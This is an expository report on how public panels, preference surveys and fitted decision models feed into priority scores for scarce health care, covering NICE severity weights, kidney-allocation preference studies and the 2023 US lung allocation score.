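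NICE had put the question of age to its Citizens Council in 2003. In May, about half the members thought age should sometimes affect which treatments NICE recommends. Some thought it never should, and others refused to say yes or no because they feared that any yes would become an excuse to withhold treatment. The NICE Citizens Council (2003) reports that by November every member agreed that age should sometimes count. Discussion may not explain all of this shift, because NICE had meanwhile reworded the question, at the members' request, to ask whether it should accept higher costs for some age groups than for others.

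The November votes match the London results quite closely. Most members accepted age as a sign of a patient's risks (22 people) or likely benefit from a treatment (25). Most rejected favouring people because of their social roles at a particular age (22) or because they had had less chance to experience life (21). These two reasons resemble the life projects and fair innings principles that the Londoners rejected 17 years later.

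### A panel that examined existing weights

In 2025 NICE asked a new panel about weights already in use. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health. It multiplies the gains from treating severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. When the panel met, NICE normally funded treatments costing up to £30,000 per QALY, so the higher weight raised the limit to £51,000. Since April 2026 the two limits have been £35,000 and £59,500.

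NICE's *Public dialogue on valuing health gains from treating severe conditions* reports that 23 people completed all four workshops, a total of ten hours. Most accepted extra weight for severe conditions but found the figures arbitrary. One way to qualify for a weight is by the number of QALYs that patients lose to the condition. A loss of 17.9 gets a weight of 1.2, while a loss of 18 gets 1.7. Some participants wanted a sliding scale, which would avoid this jump. Participants did not agree on whether the weights should be higher or lower.

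Members' opinions changed most when they learned that money for a new treatment comes out of other care. Many then wanted NICE to use the extra weight less often, and only for very effective treatments. But some also wanted NICE to raise its general cost limits, which would displace more care, so being more aware of the trade-off did not make all their views consistent.

British organisations are also consulting the public about AI in healthcare. The medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), published two reports in June to inform future rules on the safe use of AI, and the Royal College of Podiatry's *What does the public want from AI in healthcare?* announces a NICE dialogue on the subject. These consultations are about how health services should use and regulate AI, not which patients should come first, though they might show what people would expect of a learned allocation rule.

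### Turning principles into a score

A principle can enter a score as a constraint, a floor, a tie-breaker or a weight. The London panel's conclusions include an example of each.

| What members wanted | Form | What they would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone must not decide | Constraint: age earns no points | Whether life expectancy may count, since it depends so heavily on age |
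| No bed for someone very unlikely to survive | Floor: a minimum chance of survival | The minimum |
| First come, first served when it's a close call | Tie-breaker | How close is close |
| Some priority for vulnerable people | Weight | Who is vulnerable, and how many points that earns |

In the invented score, patient R ranked ahead of Q despite gaining no years of life from a transplant. If the panel sets a floor of 0.1 on the rating for expected benefit, R drops off the list.

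To turn a principle into a weight, organisers can ask how much of something else members would give up for it. Suppose a panel wants hard-to-match patients to come first unless another patient, equal in all other ways, would gain more than four extra years of life. Expected benefit earns up to 30 points on a twenty-year scale, so four years is worth 6 points (0.2 × 30). Being hard to match should therefore earn 6 points, not 10.

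A tie-breaker is harder to build. Suppose the panel decides that waiting time should only break ties. Waiting time has a weight of 20 in the invented score. P has 44 points from the other three attributes and 10 from waiting time, 54 in total. A new patient, S, has the same expected benefit as P and isn't hard to match either. S is slightly less urgent (0.7 against P's 0.8) but has waited as long as the scale allows. S gets 40 points from the other attributes and 20 from waiting time, and wins by 60 to 54. Under the panel's rule P should win, because P leads by 44 to 40 on the other attributes and so the two aren't tied.

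Cutting the weight to 5 would put P ahead, but waiting time could still overturn a smaller lead. If all ratings come in steps of 0.1, the other attributes always add up to a whole number of points, so the smallest possible lead is 1, and a weight below 1 would only break ties. If ratings can take any value, a lead can be arbitrarily small, so any weight above zero could overturn one. The program then has to rank patients on the other attributes first and use waiting time only when their totals are equal.

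With precise ratings, though, totals are almost never equal, so waiting time would hardly ever matter. The panel probably meant waiting time to decide between patients who are nearly equal, as the Londoners did when they discussed close calls. If a tie means "within 5 points", P and S are tied at 44 and 40, and S gets the organ after all.

A margin like this can also rank patients in a circle. Suppose A, B and C have 50, 46 and 42 points before waiting time, and have waited one, two and three years. B ties with A and wins on waiting time, as C does against B. But A beats C outright by 8 points, so every patient loses to someone. Fixed bands, such as 40 to 44.9 and 45 to 49.9, avoid the circle, but they separate patients with 44.9 and 45 points. The panel should see these consequences and choose between them, because otherwise a programmer will make the choice without knowing that it is a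 value judgement.

### Objections to panels

Critics point out that panels are too small to represent the public. Even if the 21 Londoners had been a random sample, the 12 votes for life expectancy would be consistent with support anywhere from about 35% to 78% in the population. They weren't, and people who volunteer for hours of discussion are unusual. In Maryland, for example, 63% of the lay participants had a degree.

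The best reply is to use a panel to find out which principles people hold after thinking about them, and then a large survey to measure how widely people share those principles. NICE is doing this with severity, using the 2025 panel's findings to inform a preference survey of a large, representative sample. But the survey respondents won't have had ten hours of discussion, so the two groups may disagree. NICE would then have to decide whether informed or typical opinion should set the weights.

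The people who run a panel can also steer it. London facilitators had to stop members from concluding that doctors know best, which was reasonable but ruled out an answer some members wanted to give. The briefing may matter even more. After two pilot forums, the Maryland organisers revised their materials and the format of the meetings. Pilot participants were much less likely than later participants to favour saving the most life-years, after adjustment for age, sex, race and area. The model implies that if 60% of later participants wanted to use that principle often or always, about 26% of similar pilot participants would. The pilot communities may have held different views, so this doesn't prove that the materials changed people's minds. Organisers could test whether they do by randomly assigning groups to different briefings.

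Using outside facilitators and publishing the briefing both help. Panel members can also resist the briefing's influence. The Londoners kept raising concerns about vulnerability, which was not among the four principles in the videos, and some proposed putting those in greatest need first.

Confident speakers can dominate a discussion. The clearest evidence comes from a study of professionals, *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*. In this Dutch exercise with fictitious patients, intensive care specialists often had the most decisive role in their teams. They knew most about prognosis, so their influence may have improved those decisions, but that expertise would not justify the same influence over values. Private ballots and mixed small groups reduce the problem, and some people may need their own sessions. National Voices, for example, reports on healthcare AI workshops with carers,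 young people and people with learning disabilities.

Even after a fair discussion, the majority can outvote a minority. Most of the 2025 NICE panel opposed extra weight for conditions that affect disadvantaged groups, but a few younger members from ethnic minorities strongly supported it. In Maryland, African American participants were much less likely than white participants to favour saving the most life-years and more likely to favour first come, first served.

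Panels can reach different conclusions. Many members of the 2025 panel wanted extra weight for conditions that affect younger people because they believed everyone deserves a fair chance at a long life. The Londoners had rejected much the same argument. Dowling, Lane and Haines (2022) found "prioritise the youngest" among the main themes in 15 studies of public preferences during COVID-19. Conclusions also vary by place. In *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020) used the Maryland method in Texas, and participants in Central Texas made family a central consideration.

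Some of these differences arise because the panels were asked different questions. Choosing which of two patients gets the last bed differs from deciding how much to pay for a type of treatment. The Londoners also met during a pandemic that was killing mostly older people. Organisers can find out how much of the difference is due to chance or facilitation by running two panels with the same question and briefing. If both panels veto a criterion, the designer has good reason to leave it out. If they disagree about a weight, the designer can calculate the scores with each panel's figure and see which patients' rankings change.

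## Handling answers that change and people who disagree

In most surveys, researchers ask each question once and then fit one set of weights to everyone's answers. That works if people would give the same answers again, and if one set of weights can represent people who disagree. Researchers have tested both assumptions with questions about kidney patients and found reasons to doubt them.

### How often people change their answers

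Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their traits to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which showed each repeated pair twice per session.

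People almost never changed their answers to the three easy pairs that were repeated. On the three hard pairs in the second study, participants gave their own usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain twenty years, had waited three and had no dependants. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, a lead too small to mean much when the same people change their answers.

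These percentages make people's answers look steadier than they are. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten counts as 80% stable, but two of those ten answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time. The published averages and spreads for the hard pairs imply that two answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time, so a designer who repeats each hard question once should expect roughly that share of answers to change.

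Carelessness explains little of the switching. Counting only answers that took at least nine seconds barely changed average stability (92% instead of 93%). On the hard pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the pair above). The number of differences between patients doesn't explain the switching either, because those in one easy pair differed on all five traits and stability was still 99%.

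Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and found that people switched more often when the two patients had similar scores under that person's own weights. Part of this link is automatic, because the repeated answers were also used to fit the weights. When someone chooses each patient in a pair equally often, the fitting brings the two scores closer together. A larger study described below avoided this problem by fitting the weights to other questions, and found the same link.

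This complicates survey design because close pairs also reveal the most about the weights. Switching answers on close pairs does little harm if the person's weights stay the same, since the logit model already treats close choices as nearly random. It does more harm if the weights are changing.

To check for that, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of two sessions from the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap isn't a fair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which made them more precise, while each single-session model used only 60 answers. Even an artificial respondent who followed a fixed rule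 perfectly reached only 89% agreement between sessions. Perhaps half of the apparent change between sessions therefore comes from having too few answers to estimate a person's rule precisely.

### Changes of mind and noise

Suppose one person chooses between P and Q in four sessions and answers Q, Q, P, P, while another answers Q, P, Q, P. Both split evenly, but the first may have changed their mind while the second seems to be wavering. The weights should change to match if the first person has decided on reflection that urgency matters more, but not if the second is just tired or distracted. Four answers are too few to tell a change of mind from wavering, because a person who answered by tossing a coin would switch exactly once, in the middle, one time in eight.

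Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate the two on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The patients had eight traits. People changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers measured how consistently each person answered the repeated pairs, and how well the rules fitted to different sessions agreed, after allowing for chance agreement. They then divided participants at the median of each measure.

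| Answers to repeated pairs | Rule fitted to each session | People | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few traits and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Changing | 49 | Began with more traits, then narrowed in the same way |
| Changing | Stable | 55 | Used many traits throughout, with little change |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | Used many traits and shifted their importance a great deal |

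People in the third group seem to have settled but complicated rules and to waver on close calls. The fourth group is harder to interpret because inconsistent answers make every fitted rule less precise, so some of these people may only seem to be changing their rules. The groups are also relative, since dividing at the median puts about half the participants on the "changing" side no matter how steady everyone is.

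Even the narrowing in the first two groups could mean either that people worked out what they cared about or that they got tired and started looking at one line of the description. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why an individual changed, and that researchers need to ask for reasons.

A designer can partly distinguish noise from real changes of mind without asking people why their answers changed. A session in this study lasted about 22 minutes, too short for much moral development. If people contradict themselves as often within a session as between sessions a week apart, most of the switching is probably noise, and averaging the answers is reasonable. If contradictions are more common between sessions and mostly run in one direction, the designer should ask people what changed and use the later answers from those who can explain.

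Instability also makes people's answers harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the fourth group than for the first. A single language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only five points, but it made more errors in every group. For the fourth group, predictions also usually got worse as more questions separated the test answers from the training answers.

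Some prediction error is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time, no rule can predict more than 80% of their answers to it. Poor prediction can mean that the fitted weights are wrong, or that they are right and the person is inconsistent.

### What people do when they choose

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans while they chose between the kidney patients in three pairs. Two of the pairs were hard ones from the study by Boerstler and colleagues.

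Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise reshaped a trait's scale. Some counted only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. One of them said that whether one child or two lose a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Evidently, a single fact in a briefing can lead people to adopt a threshold.

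Many participants also simplified the choice by ignoring any trait on which the patients differed only slightly, such as waiting time when the gap was two years, and deciding on the rest. Some went through the traits in a fixed order and looked at dependants only if the years of life gained were close. Others counted each patient's advantages and gave more weight to the important ones. A few let one trait depend on another, for example by counting dependants only when they were young.

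Four people changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their decisions, and some wanted more information about the patients. Missing information may explain some of the switching in the repeated surveys, since people could make different assumptions about a patient on different days and change their answers without changing their values.

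A threshold can change who gets an organ, as can any change of rating scale. If waiting time in the invented score earned its full 20 points at or above the middle of the scale and none below it, P would beat Q by 64 to 57.

A designer can build this kind of threshold into a rating scale. Elimination is harder to build in, because a rating scale scores one patient at a time, and whether a two-year difference is small enough to ignore depends on both patients. Ignoring small differences can also produce a circular ranking, as the panel's rule for near-ties did.

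When the interviewers showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, many said that giving weights to traits came closest to what they had done. They could say which traits mattered more but not by how much. This gives some support to weighted scores as a rough description of people's views, though people's spoken explanations may differ from what drove their choices.

### Models that learn thresholds

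Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn some of these rules. It first converts each trait into a contribution, h, and then compares the totals:

Pr(A over B) = σ( [h₁(a₁) + … + hₙ(aₙ)] − [h₁(b₁) + … + hₙ(bₙ)] )

Here a and b are the two patients' traits, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the logit model. The logit model requires every h to be a straight line, but the new model allows any shape that never switches between rising and falling, including a step. The shape for one trait can also depend on the value of another.

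The researchers fitted this model to each person's answers from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues and tested it on answers they had held back. They also fitted a logit model and a decision tree, which predicts an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

| Respondents | New model | Logit model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (15 people) | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| Second study (40 people) | 90% | 89% | 79% |
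| Five simulated respondents | 89% | 85% | 82% |

For real people, the new model is much better than decision trees but either no better than the logit model or better by a single point. Its clearer lead on the simulated respondents is less impressive, because the researchers programmed them to use thresholds and similar rules. That test shows the method can find a threshold when there is one. Most randomly chosen pairs are also easy enough that a slightly wrong scale gives the right answer, so overall accuracy hides mistakes about patients near a threshold.

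The stronger reason to use the model is that it produces a rating scale for each trait that people can inspect and correct. For one participant, the first dependant mattered far more than the second, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependants. The logit model identified which traits mattered to this person but not these details. Cousins and colleagues haven't yet tested whether participants recognise their own views in these scales, but call for studies that do. The model also can't represent people who ignore small differences, because it converts each patient's traits into ratings before comparing the patients.

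### Combining people who disagree

Once each person has a fitted rule, the designer has to combine the rules. Averaging their settings can go badly wrong, because the averaged rule may favor a patient whom no one's own rule favors. Suppose half the public thinks patients should get 20 points for waiting once they have waited two years, and none before then, while the other half would set the threshold at eight years. Patients T and U are the same except that T is slightly more urgent (0.7 against 0.6) and has waited four years, while U has waited six. Both get the 20 points under the first group's rule and neither does under the second's, so T leads by 4 points on urgency under both rules. Averaging the two thresholds gives five years, so U gets the 20 points, T gets none, and U leads by 16.

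A designer who averages the two thresholds will set the new one at five years. U then gets 20 points for waiting and T gets none, so U wins by 16 points, although each person's own rule puts T first.

The designer can avoid this by scoring each patient under every person's rule and averaging the scores. T and U each get an average of 10 points for waiting, and T stays ahead by 4. A patient who scores higher than another under every rule also has the higher average score. Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores when everyone uses the same rating scales. Before averaging, the analyst should scale each person's coefficients to add up to 100, because otherwise people who answer more consistently will have more influence.

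Averaged weights can still produce a choice that neither side would make. In the conjoint example, the urgency camp's weights for urgency, expected benefit, waiting time and being hard to match were 70, 0, 20 and 10, and the benefit camp's were 10, 60, 20 and 10. Suppose the urgency camp now has 60% of the people, so the average weights are 46, 24, 20 and 10. A new patient, V, rates 0.7 for both urgency and expected benefit, and 0.5 for both waiting time and being hard to match. The table compares averaging with two other methods, voting and sampling.

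| Patient | Urgency camp's score | Benefit camp's score | Average score | Votes from ten people | Chance under sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 66 | 42 | 56.4 | 12 | 60% |
| Q | 51 | 75 | 60.6 | 8 | 40% |
| V | 64 | 64 | 64 | 10 | 0% |

Averaging gives the organ to V, who is neither camp's first choice. This may be an acceptable result, because V is second for both camps and only two points behind P for the larger one. But a committee that sees only "46 for urgency" would not know that the figure is a compromise between two opposed groups.

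*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) used voting to build a rule for distributing donated food. Each person's fitted rule ranks all the options, and that ranking counts as the person's vote. The paper used the Borda rule, which gives an option one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. With three patients, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. P wins in the example because the larger camp puts P first, and the result doesn't change because the other camp puts P far behind.

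Voting has a further drawback for a waiting list. Suppose two more patients join who are like Q, but both camps rank them just behind Q. The benefit camp now puts three patients between Q and P. The totals for the original patients become 24 for P, 22 for V and 28 for Q, so the organ goes to Q even though nothing about P or Q has changed. Patients would find it hard to accept that their order depends on who else joined the list that week, which doesn't happen with a fixed composite score.

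The third method draws a set of weights at random from the range that people hold. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried this with the answers from the earlier kidney exchange survey. Freedman estimated how the weights for age, drinking and cancer vary across the population, rather than a single strength for each patient profile. Whenever a new patient-donor pair joined the simulated exchange, the computer drew one set of weights and used it to score everyone who could receive that donor's kidney. As in the original study, the scores only broke ties between sets of trades that gave the same number of transplants.

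Freedman compared three versions over 50 simulated runs of five years each, and recorded the rank of each recipient's profile under the sampled weights, from 1 (most favoured) to 8 (least favoured). The median rank was 3.24 with sampling, 3.66 with one pooled set of strengths and 4.06 with no preferences. All three versions matched about the same share of patients overall, but sampling spread the matches more evenly across profiles than the pooled strengths did.

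The better rank is weak evidence for sampling, because the same sampled weights were used to choose the recipients and to score the result, so sampling was almost bound to do well. Those weights also weren't the views of any actual person, including the donor. Sampling did spread matches more evenly, and it may be fair to let minority views decide some cases. But it would also let a minority's prejudices decide some cases. If 5% of people wanted to put a certain group last, that group would come last about one time in twenty.

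For a published organ score, averaging seems the best of the three methods. It gives fixed weights that patients can check, and it never reverses a ranking everyone agrees on. Sampling is easier to defend as a tie-breaker, where the alternative is often a plain lottery. No method of combining answers removes a deep disagreement, so anyone who uses the average should publish each camp's weights beside it.

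### When people would rather flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when respondents don't have to choose. They asked two groups of about 60 people 15 questions about kidney patients. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could flip a coin instead.

One group of people had to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, while another group could also flip a coin and did so 30% of the time. Researchers often assume that people who flip a coin are indifferent and would otherwise split evenly. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair got 83% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin, that share is 77% if the coin flips are split evenly and 89% if they are left out. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular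 patient when people had to choose. Many people who want to flip a coin therefore do lean one way, but they don't think the difference should decide who gets a kidney.

The effect can be large even when patients differ only slightly. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly chose the patient who drank less when they had to pick one, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. A forced-choice survey would therefore record near-unanimous support for penalising one extra drink a week, and a model fitted to it could give drinking a large weight that few people want.

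In a second study, the researchers fitted several explanations of coin-flipping to the answers of 106 people. For 29 people, the best explanation was that they flip a coin when the patients are too close to choose between. For another 22, it was that they flip a coin when both patients have strong claims. Each fit used only 20 answers, so these numbers are rough, but no single explanation worked for everyone.

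If a respondent chooses the coin because the patients seem equally deserving, the rule can treat them as tied and use a lottery or waiting time. If the respondent chooses it to avoid being responsible for the decision, the answer isn't evidence about the patients. Surveys can offer these reasons as separate options, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", which *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) used when testing language models. They can also ask people who choose the coin which way they lean. Their answers help to estimate the weights, and the coin flips show how large a difference in score has to be before people want it to count.

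### Letting people correct their own rule

None of these methods shows whether people accept the resulting rule. Lee and colleagues included a step for this in their food project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff had often matched donations by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors.

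Participants first compared pairs of possible recipients, and a computer fitted a weighted sum to their answers. They could then write their own rule, giving points to factors such as distance, poverty and the time since the last donation. If writing the rule changed their views, they answered a new set of comparisons and the computer fitted the weights again. The researchers then showed them both rules, with examples of the decisions each would produce, and asked which represented them better. They used the chosen rules to cast participants' votes on each donation.

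Lee and colleagues found that participants were confident their rules represented their beliefs and thought the combined rule was fair. When the researchers applied it to past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the staff had, and the journeys were no less efficient. But the participants were volunteers who gave many hours over a year, and eight dropped out after the first sessions. The people who ate the food did not take part. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them, which in organ allocation would be like asking hospitals to speak for patients.

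Accepting one's own fitted rule doesn't mean accepting the combined one. In the three-patient example, members of the urgency camp might agree that the weights 70, 0, 20 and 10 describe their views perfectly and still object when the combined rule gives V the organ. An organ project therefore needs two reviews, one of each person's own rule and one of the combined score.

A review should show people the exchange rates, the rating scales, a ranked list of past patients, and any cases where the fitted rule contradicts their answers. For each contradiction, they can then decide whether the rule or their answer was wrong.

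People may also correct a rule to match how they like to think of themselves. In the repeated survey by Keswani and colleagues, the participants with the most stable answers relied on few traits but rated a larger number as important. After a correction, the designer can ask for some new choices to check whether the person stands by it. If the new choices contradict the corrected rule, the designer should point this out and ask again.

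### Tests before calling weights endorsed

To measure how consistently people answer, the designer can show about six pairs twice in one session and again at least a week later, with the patients' positions switched. Half the pairs should be easy and half hard. Frequent changes on the easy pairs mean people are careless or confused. On the hard pairs, giving the same answer about 80% of the time would be in line with the kidney studies.

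Boerstler and colleagues argue that policies on such serious matters should not rest on studies that never check whether answers change. They didn't test whether the group's overall preferences moved, which matters more for a public score. Individual changes can cancel out, as they did in Sullivan's experiment with cats, but not if tiredness pushes everyone towards the same trait. The designer should fit the group's weights separately to each session, apply both sets to past match runs, and count how often a different patient comes first.

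The designer should next test whether the weights predict answers that were held back, preferably from a later session. Even a perfect rule will miss some of them, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. If someone gives their usual answer to a hard question 80% of the time, a perfect rule will predict 80% of their answers, while their own previous answer will predict only 68%. Good weights should therefore predict answers to hard questions better than the person's previous answer does. They should also beat a rule that uses only the person's favourite trait, since otherwise they add nothing to it. The designer should report accuracy on hard questions separately, because easy ones can push overall accuracy close to 90% for almost any sensible rule.

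People reviewing their own fitted rule may accept whatever they see, so their acceptance needs a check. Each person can choose between their own rule and another participant's without knowing which is which, as respondents did when choosing between policies in the study by Johnston and colleagues. If only about half choose their own, the fitted rules don't represent people well enough for their acceptance to mean much.

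The designer should also decide in advance how many people have to accept the combined score, and count each camp separately. Suppose 60% of people are in the urgency camp and 40% are in the benefit camp. If 90% of the urgency camp accepts the score but only 20% of the benefit camp does, overall acceptance is 62%, which would pass a simple majority test. Saying that the public had endorsed those weights would be misleading, because four in five members of the benefit camp saw them and rejected them.

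## Turning elicited priorities into a working score: lung allocation in the United States

Lungs were the first organ that OPTN, the American transplant network, moved to a composite score. The old policy sorted patients into 36 classes, and a very urgent patient 251 nautical miles from the donor hospital could rank behind a much healthier one 249 miles away. An analysis of that policy's implicit weights put distance at 81% of the score for adult donors. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for the board that had to approve the new weights, describes how the lung committee chose them.

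### The priority exercise

The committee put an analytic hierarchy exercise online in 2020 and asked patient groups, professional societies and people at regional meetings to share it. The 196 people who took part favoured children, survival after transplant, survival on the waiting list, and patients whose biology makes them hard to match. Past living donors and efficient placement, meaning less travel and cost, generally ranked lower.

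Respondents from organ procurement organisations disagreed with the others. They knew the practical difficulties best, but they also stood to gain from a rule that made their work easier. Pooling the answers hid this disagreement, and the network was arguing about the same issue five years later.

The briefing's figures for the exercise are inconsistent. Respondents apparently gave about 25% to each kind of survival, 20% to children, 12% to past living donors and 10% to efficiency. That leaves 8% for biology, but Miller and Alcorn elsewhere put biology at about 40% and call it the respondents' most important concern. Anyone using the exercise as a standard would need to check the figures against the committee's separate report of the results.

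### Simulations and trade-off curves

The committee then asked the national transplant registry to simulate possible scores. Each simulation uses real donors and candidates from past years, ranks the candidates by the proposed score, predicts who would accept each offer, and counts the resulting transplants and deaths.

In the first round, the registry tested four sets of weights. Two were meant to be close to the results of the exercise, one gave 40% to efficiency, and one gave 40% to biology. The second round tested efficiency at 10%, 15% and 20%. It also compared equal weights for the two kinds of survival with the old policy's formula, which counted waiting-list survival twice as heavily.

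| Simulated score | Waiting-list deaths | Recipients who died within two years | Median distance (nautical miles) | Lungs expected to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 435 | 23.4% | 195 | 81% |
| Equal survival weights, efficiency 10% | 260 | 23.4% | 353 | 79% |
| Equal survival weights, efficiency 15% | 269 | 23.6% | 283 | 73% |
| Equal survival weights, efficiency 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 | 69% |
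| Waiting-list survival doubled, efficiency 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 | 78% |
| Waiting-list survival doubled, efficiency 15% | 236 | 24.1% | 288 | 74% |
| Waiting-list survival doubled, efficiency 20% | 247 | 23.9% | 245 | 71% |

All six scores cut waiting-list deaths by more than a third. Lungs travelled farther but were flown less often, because the scores gave extra points to hospitals within driving distance and reserved most long flights for urgent patients. Under the old policy, hospitals had brought lungs from farthest away for their least urgent patients.

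Miller and Alcorn report that equal weights of 25% gave the best combined survival, but the reason is unclear from these figures. With efficiency at 10%, doubling the weight on waiting-list survival prevents 29 more deaths on the list and raises two-year deaths among recipients by 0.27 percentage points. Those extra deaths would cancel the gain only if the simulation included about 10,700 recipients, and only a few thousand people a year receive lung transplants in the United States. The committee may have combined the two kinds of survival differently. The exercise gives equal weights better support, because most respondents thought the two kinds of survival were equally important.

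Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied machine learning to data from the simulation model and drew trade-off curves. One curve plotted deaths against median travel distance as the weight on efficiency changed. Reducing a high weight prevented many deaths and added few miles, but once the weight was low, further reductions prevented few deaths and added many miles. The committee used this curve and the first simulations to narrow the choice of efficiency weight to 10%, 15% and 20%.

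Other curves showed where extra weight stopped helping. Miller and Alcorn report no further gain for children above a weight of 30%, but later say that children's transplant rates changed little above 20%. Below 10%, the rates varied widely and were sometimes low. For blood type, the MIT analysis suggested that a weight above 10% would overcompensate and leave patients with types A and AB worse off than those with O and B.

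The final choice was still a value judgement. In the simulations with equal survival weights, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% shortened the median journey by 70 miles and added nine deaths. The committee kept the weight at 10%, in line with the elicitation exercise.

### The weights adopted in 2023

| Attribute | Exercise | Adopted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | about 25% | 25% |
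| Survival after transplant | about 25% | 25% |
| Blood type, immune sensitivity and height | 8% or 40% | 15% (5% each) |
| Being under 18 when listed | 20% | 20% |
| Having been a living donor | about 12% | 5% |
| Efficiency | 10% | 10% |

The clearest departure is the weight for living donors. The committee argued that past donors very rarely need lungs and that a weight of 12% would take points from something else. This is a weak reason, because if the other weights had all shrunk in proportion, candidates who had never donated would have kept the same order among themselves. The higher weight would have changed the ranking only in the rare cases when a past donor was on the list.

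In a less visible departure, the committee took the weight from the exercise's question about one-year survival after transplant and applied it to five-year survival. Nobody had asked the 196 participants how much five-year survival should count. Five years is still probably the better measure, because respondents had complained that one year was too short and the registry found five-year predictions about as reliable as one-year ones.

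The committee also had to choose the rating scales, which participants had not seen. Survival after transplant earns points in a straight line, about five for each extra year. Urgency follows a curve. If a patient would live d days of the next year without a transplant, the points are

25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

A patient expected to live 10 days gets 22.8 points, and one expected to live 20 days gets 20.8. Between 300 and 310 days, the same ten-day difference changes the score by only 0.16 points. The committee reasoned that a patient who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining time with each day lost, while one who can wait a hundred days loses only 1%.

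We can use this formula to calculate how much more urgent an adult's case must be to rank level with a child's. A 15-year-old expected to live 300 days gets 0.8 points for urgency and 20 for age. An otherwise identical adult would need to be within about 20 days of death to match that score. Committee members looked at such trade-offs before settling the weights, and the network published an interactive tool that let anyone change the weights and see the effect on sample match runs.

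The tool also helped the committee answer an objection about younger children. The urgency formula works only from age 12, so the committee gave children under 12 a fixed 18.6 points for survival after transplant and either 1.9 or 0.4 for urgency. Public commenters pointed out that a teenager could get up to 25 for urgency. The committee found infants and teenagers mixed together near the top of sample lists, so it kept the fixed scores.

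Some commenters also warned in 2021 that the score might miss logistical problems, and asked the committee to track how long it took to place lungs. The committee agreed, but the network had no data on whether flights were available. The simulations had predicted distances and flights, but the main results did not include the number of hospitals that staff would have to contact for each donor.

### Results since March 2023

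The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. Patients with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs suit patients of every blood type, so they face more competition. In September 2023, the network changed how the score treats blood type to correct for this. OPTN (2025) compares the two years after this correction with the two years before the new score. Transplant rates rose and waiting times fell for every blood type, and deaths on the waiting list fell significantly among patients with types B and O. ConsultantLive's *Lung Transplant Waitlist Outcomes Improved After 2023 Allocation System Change* reports conference data that show improvement especially among the sickest patients.

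As the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, told the committee, a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this came from the score. But the fall in deaths is consistent with what the simulations predicted.

The predictions for blood type were less accurate. The registry had estimated from its modelling that a weight of about 5% would do most to even out access, but transplant rates rose less for type O patients than for everyone else, and the gap widened. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), finds that the gap persists. In 2025, researchers simulated blood-type weights from 0% to 50%. Higher weights narrowed the gap without closing it, and total deaths and travel distance hardly changed. The earlier warning about overcompensation was probably too cautious. Such warnings can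 rest on old data. The MIT curves for distance and deaths, for example, used patients from 2009 to 2011.

In October 2025, the committee proposed a new blood-type scale based on these simulations. The board put this work on hold so that the committee could first deal with another problem HRSA had raised.

### Lungs offered out of sequence

An organ goes out of sequence when a procurement organisation offers it to someone other than the next candidate on the match run. In *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that this happened in 10% of lung transplants under the new score, up from 4% before. These lungs tended to be medically complex and to go to less urgent patients.

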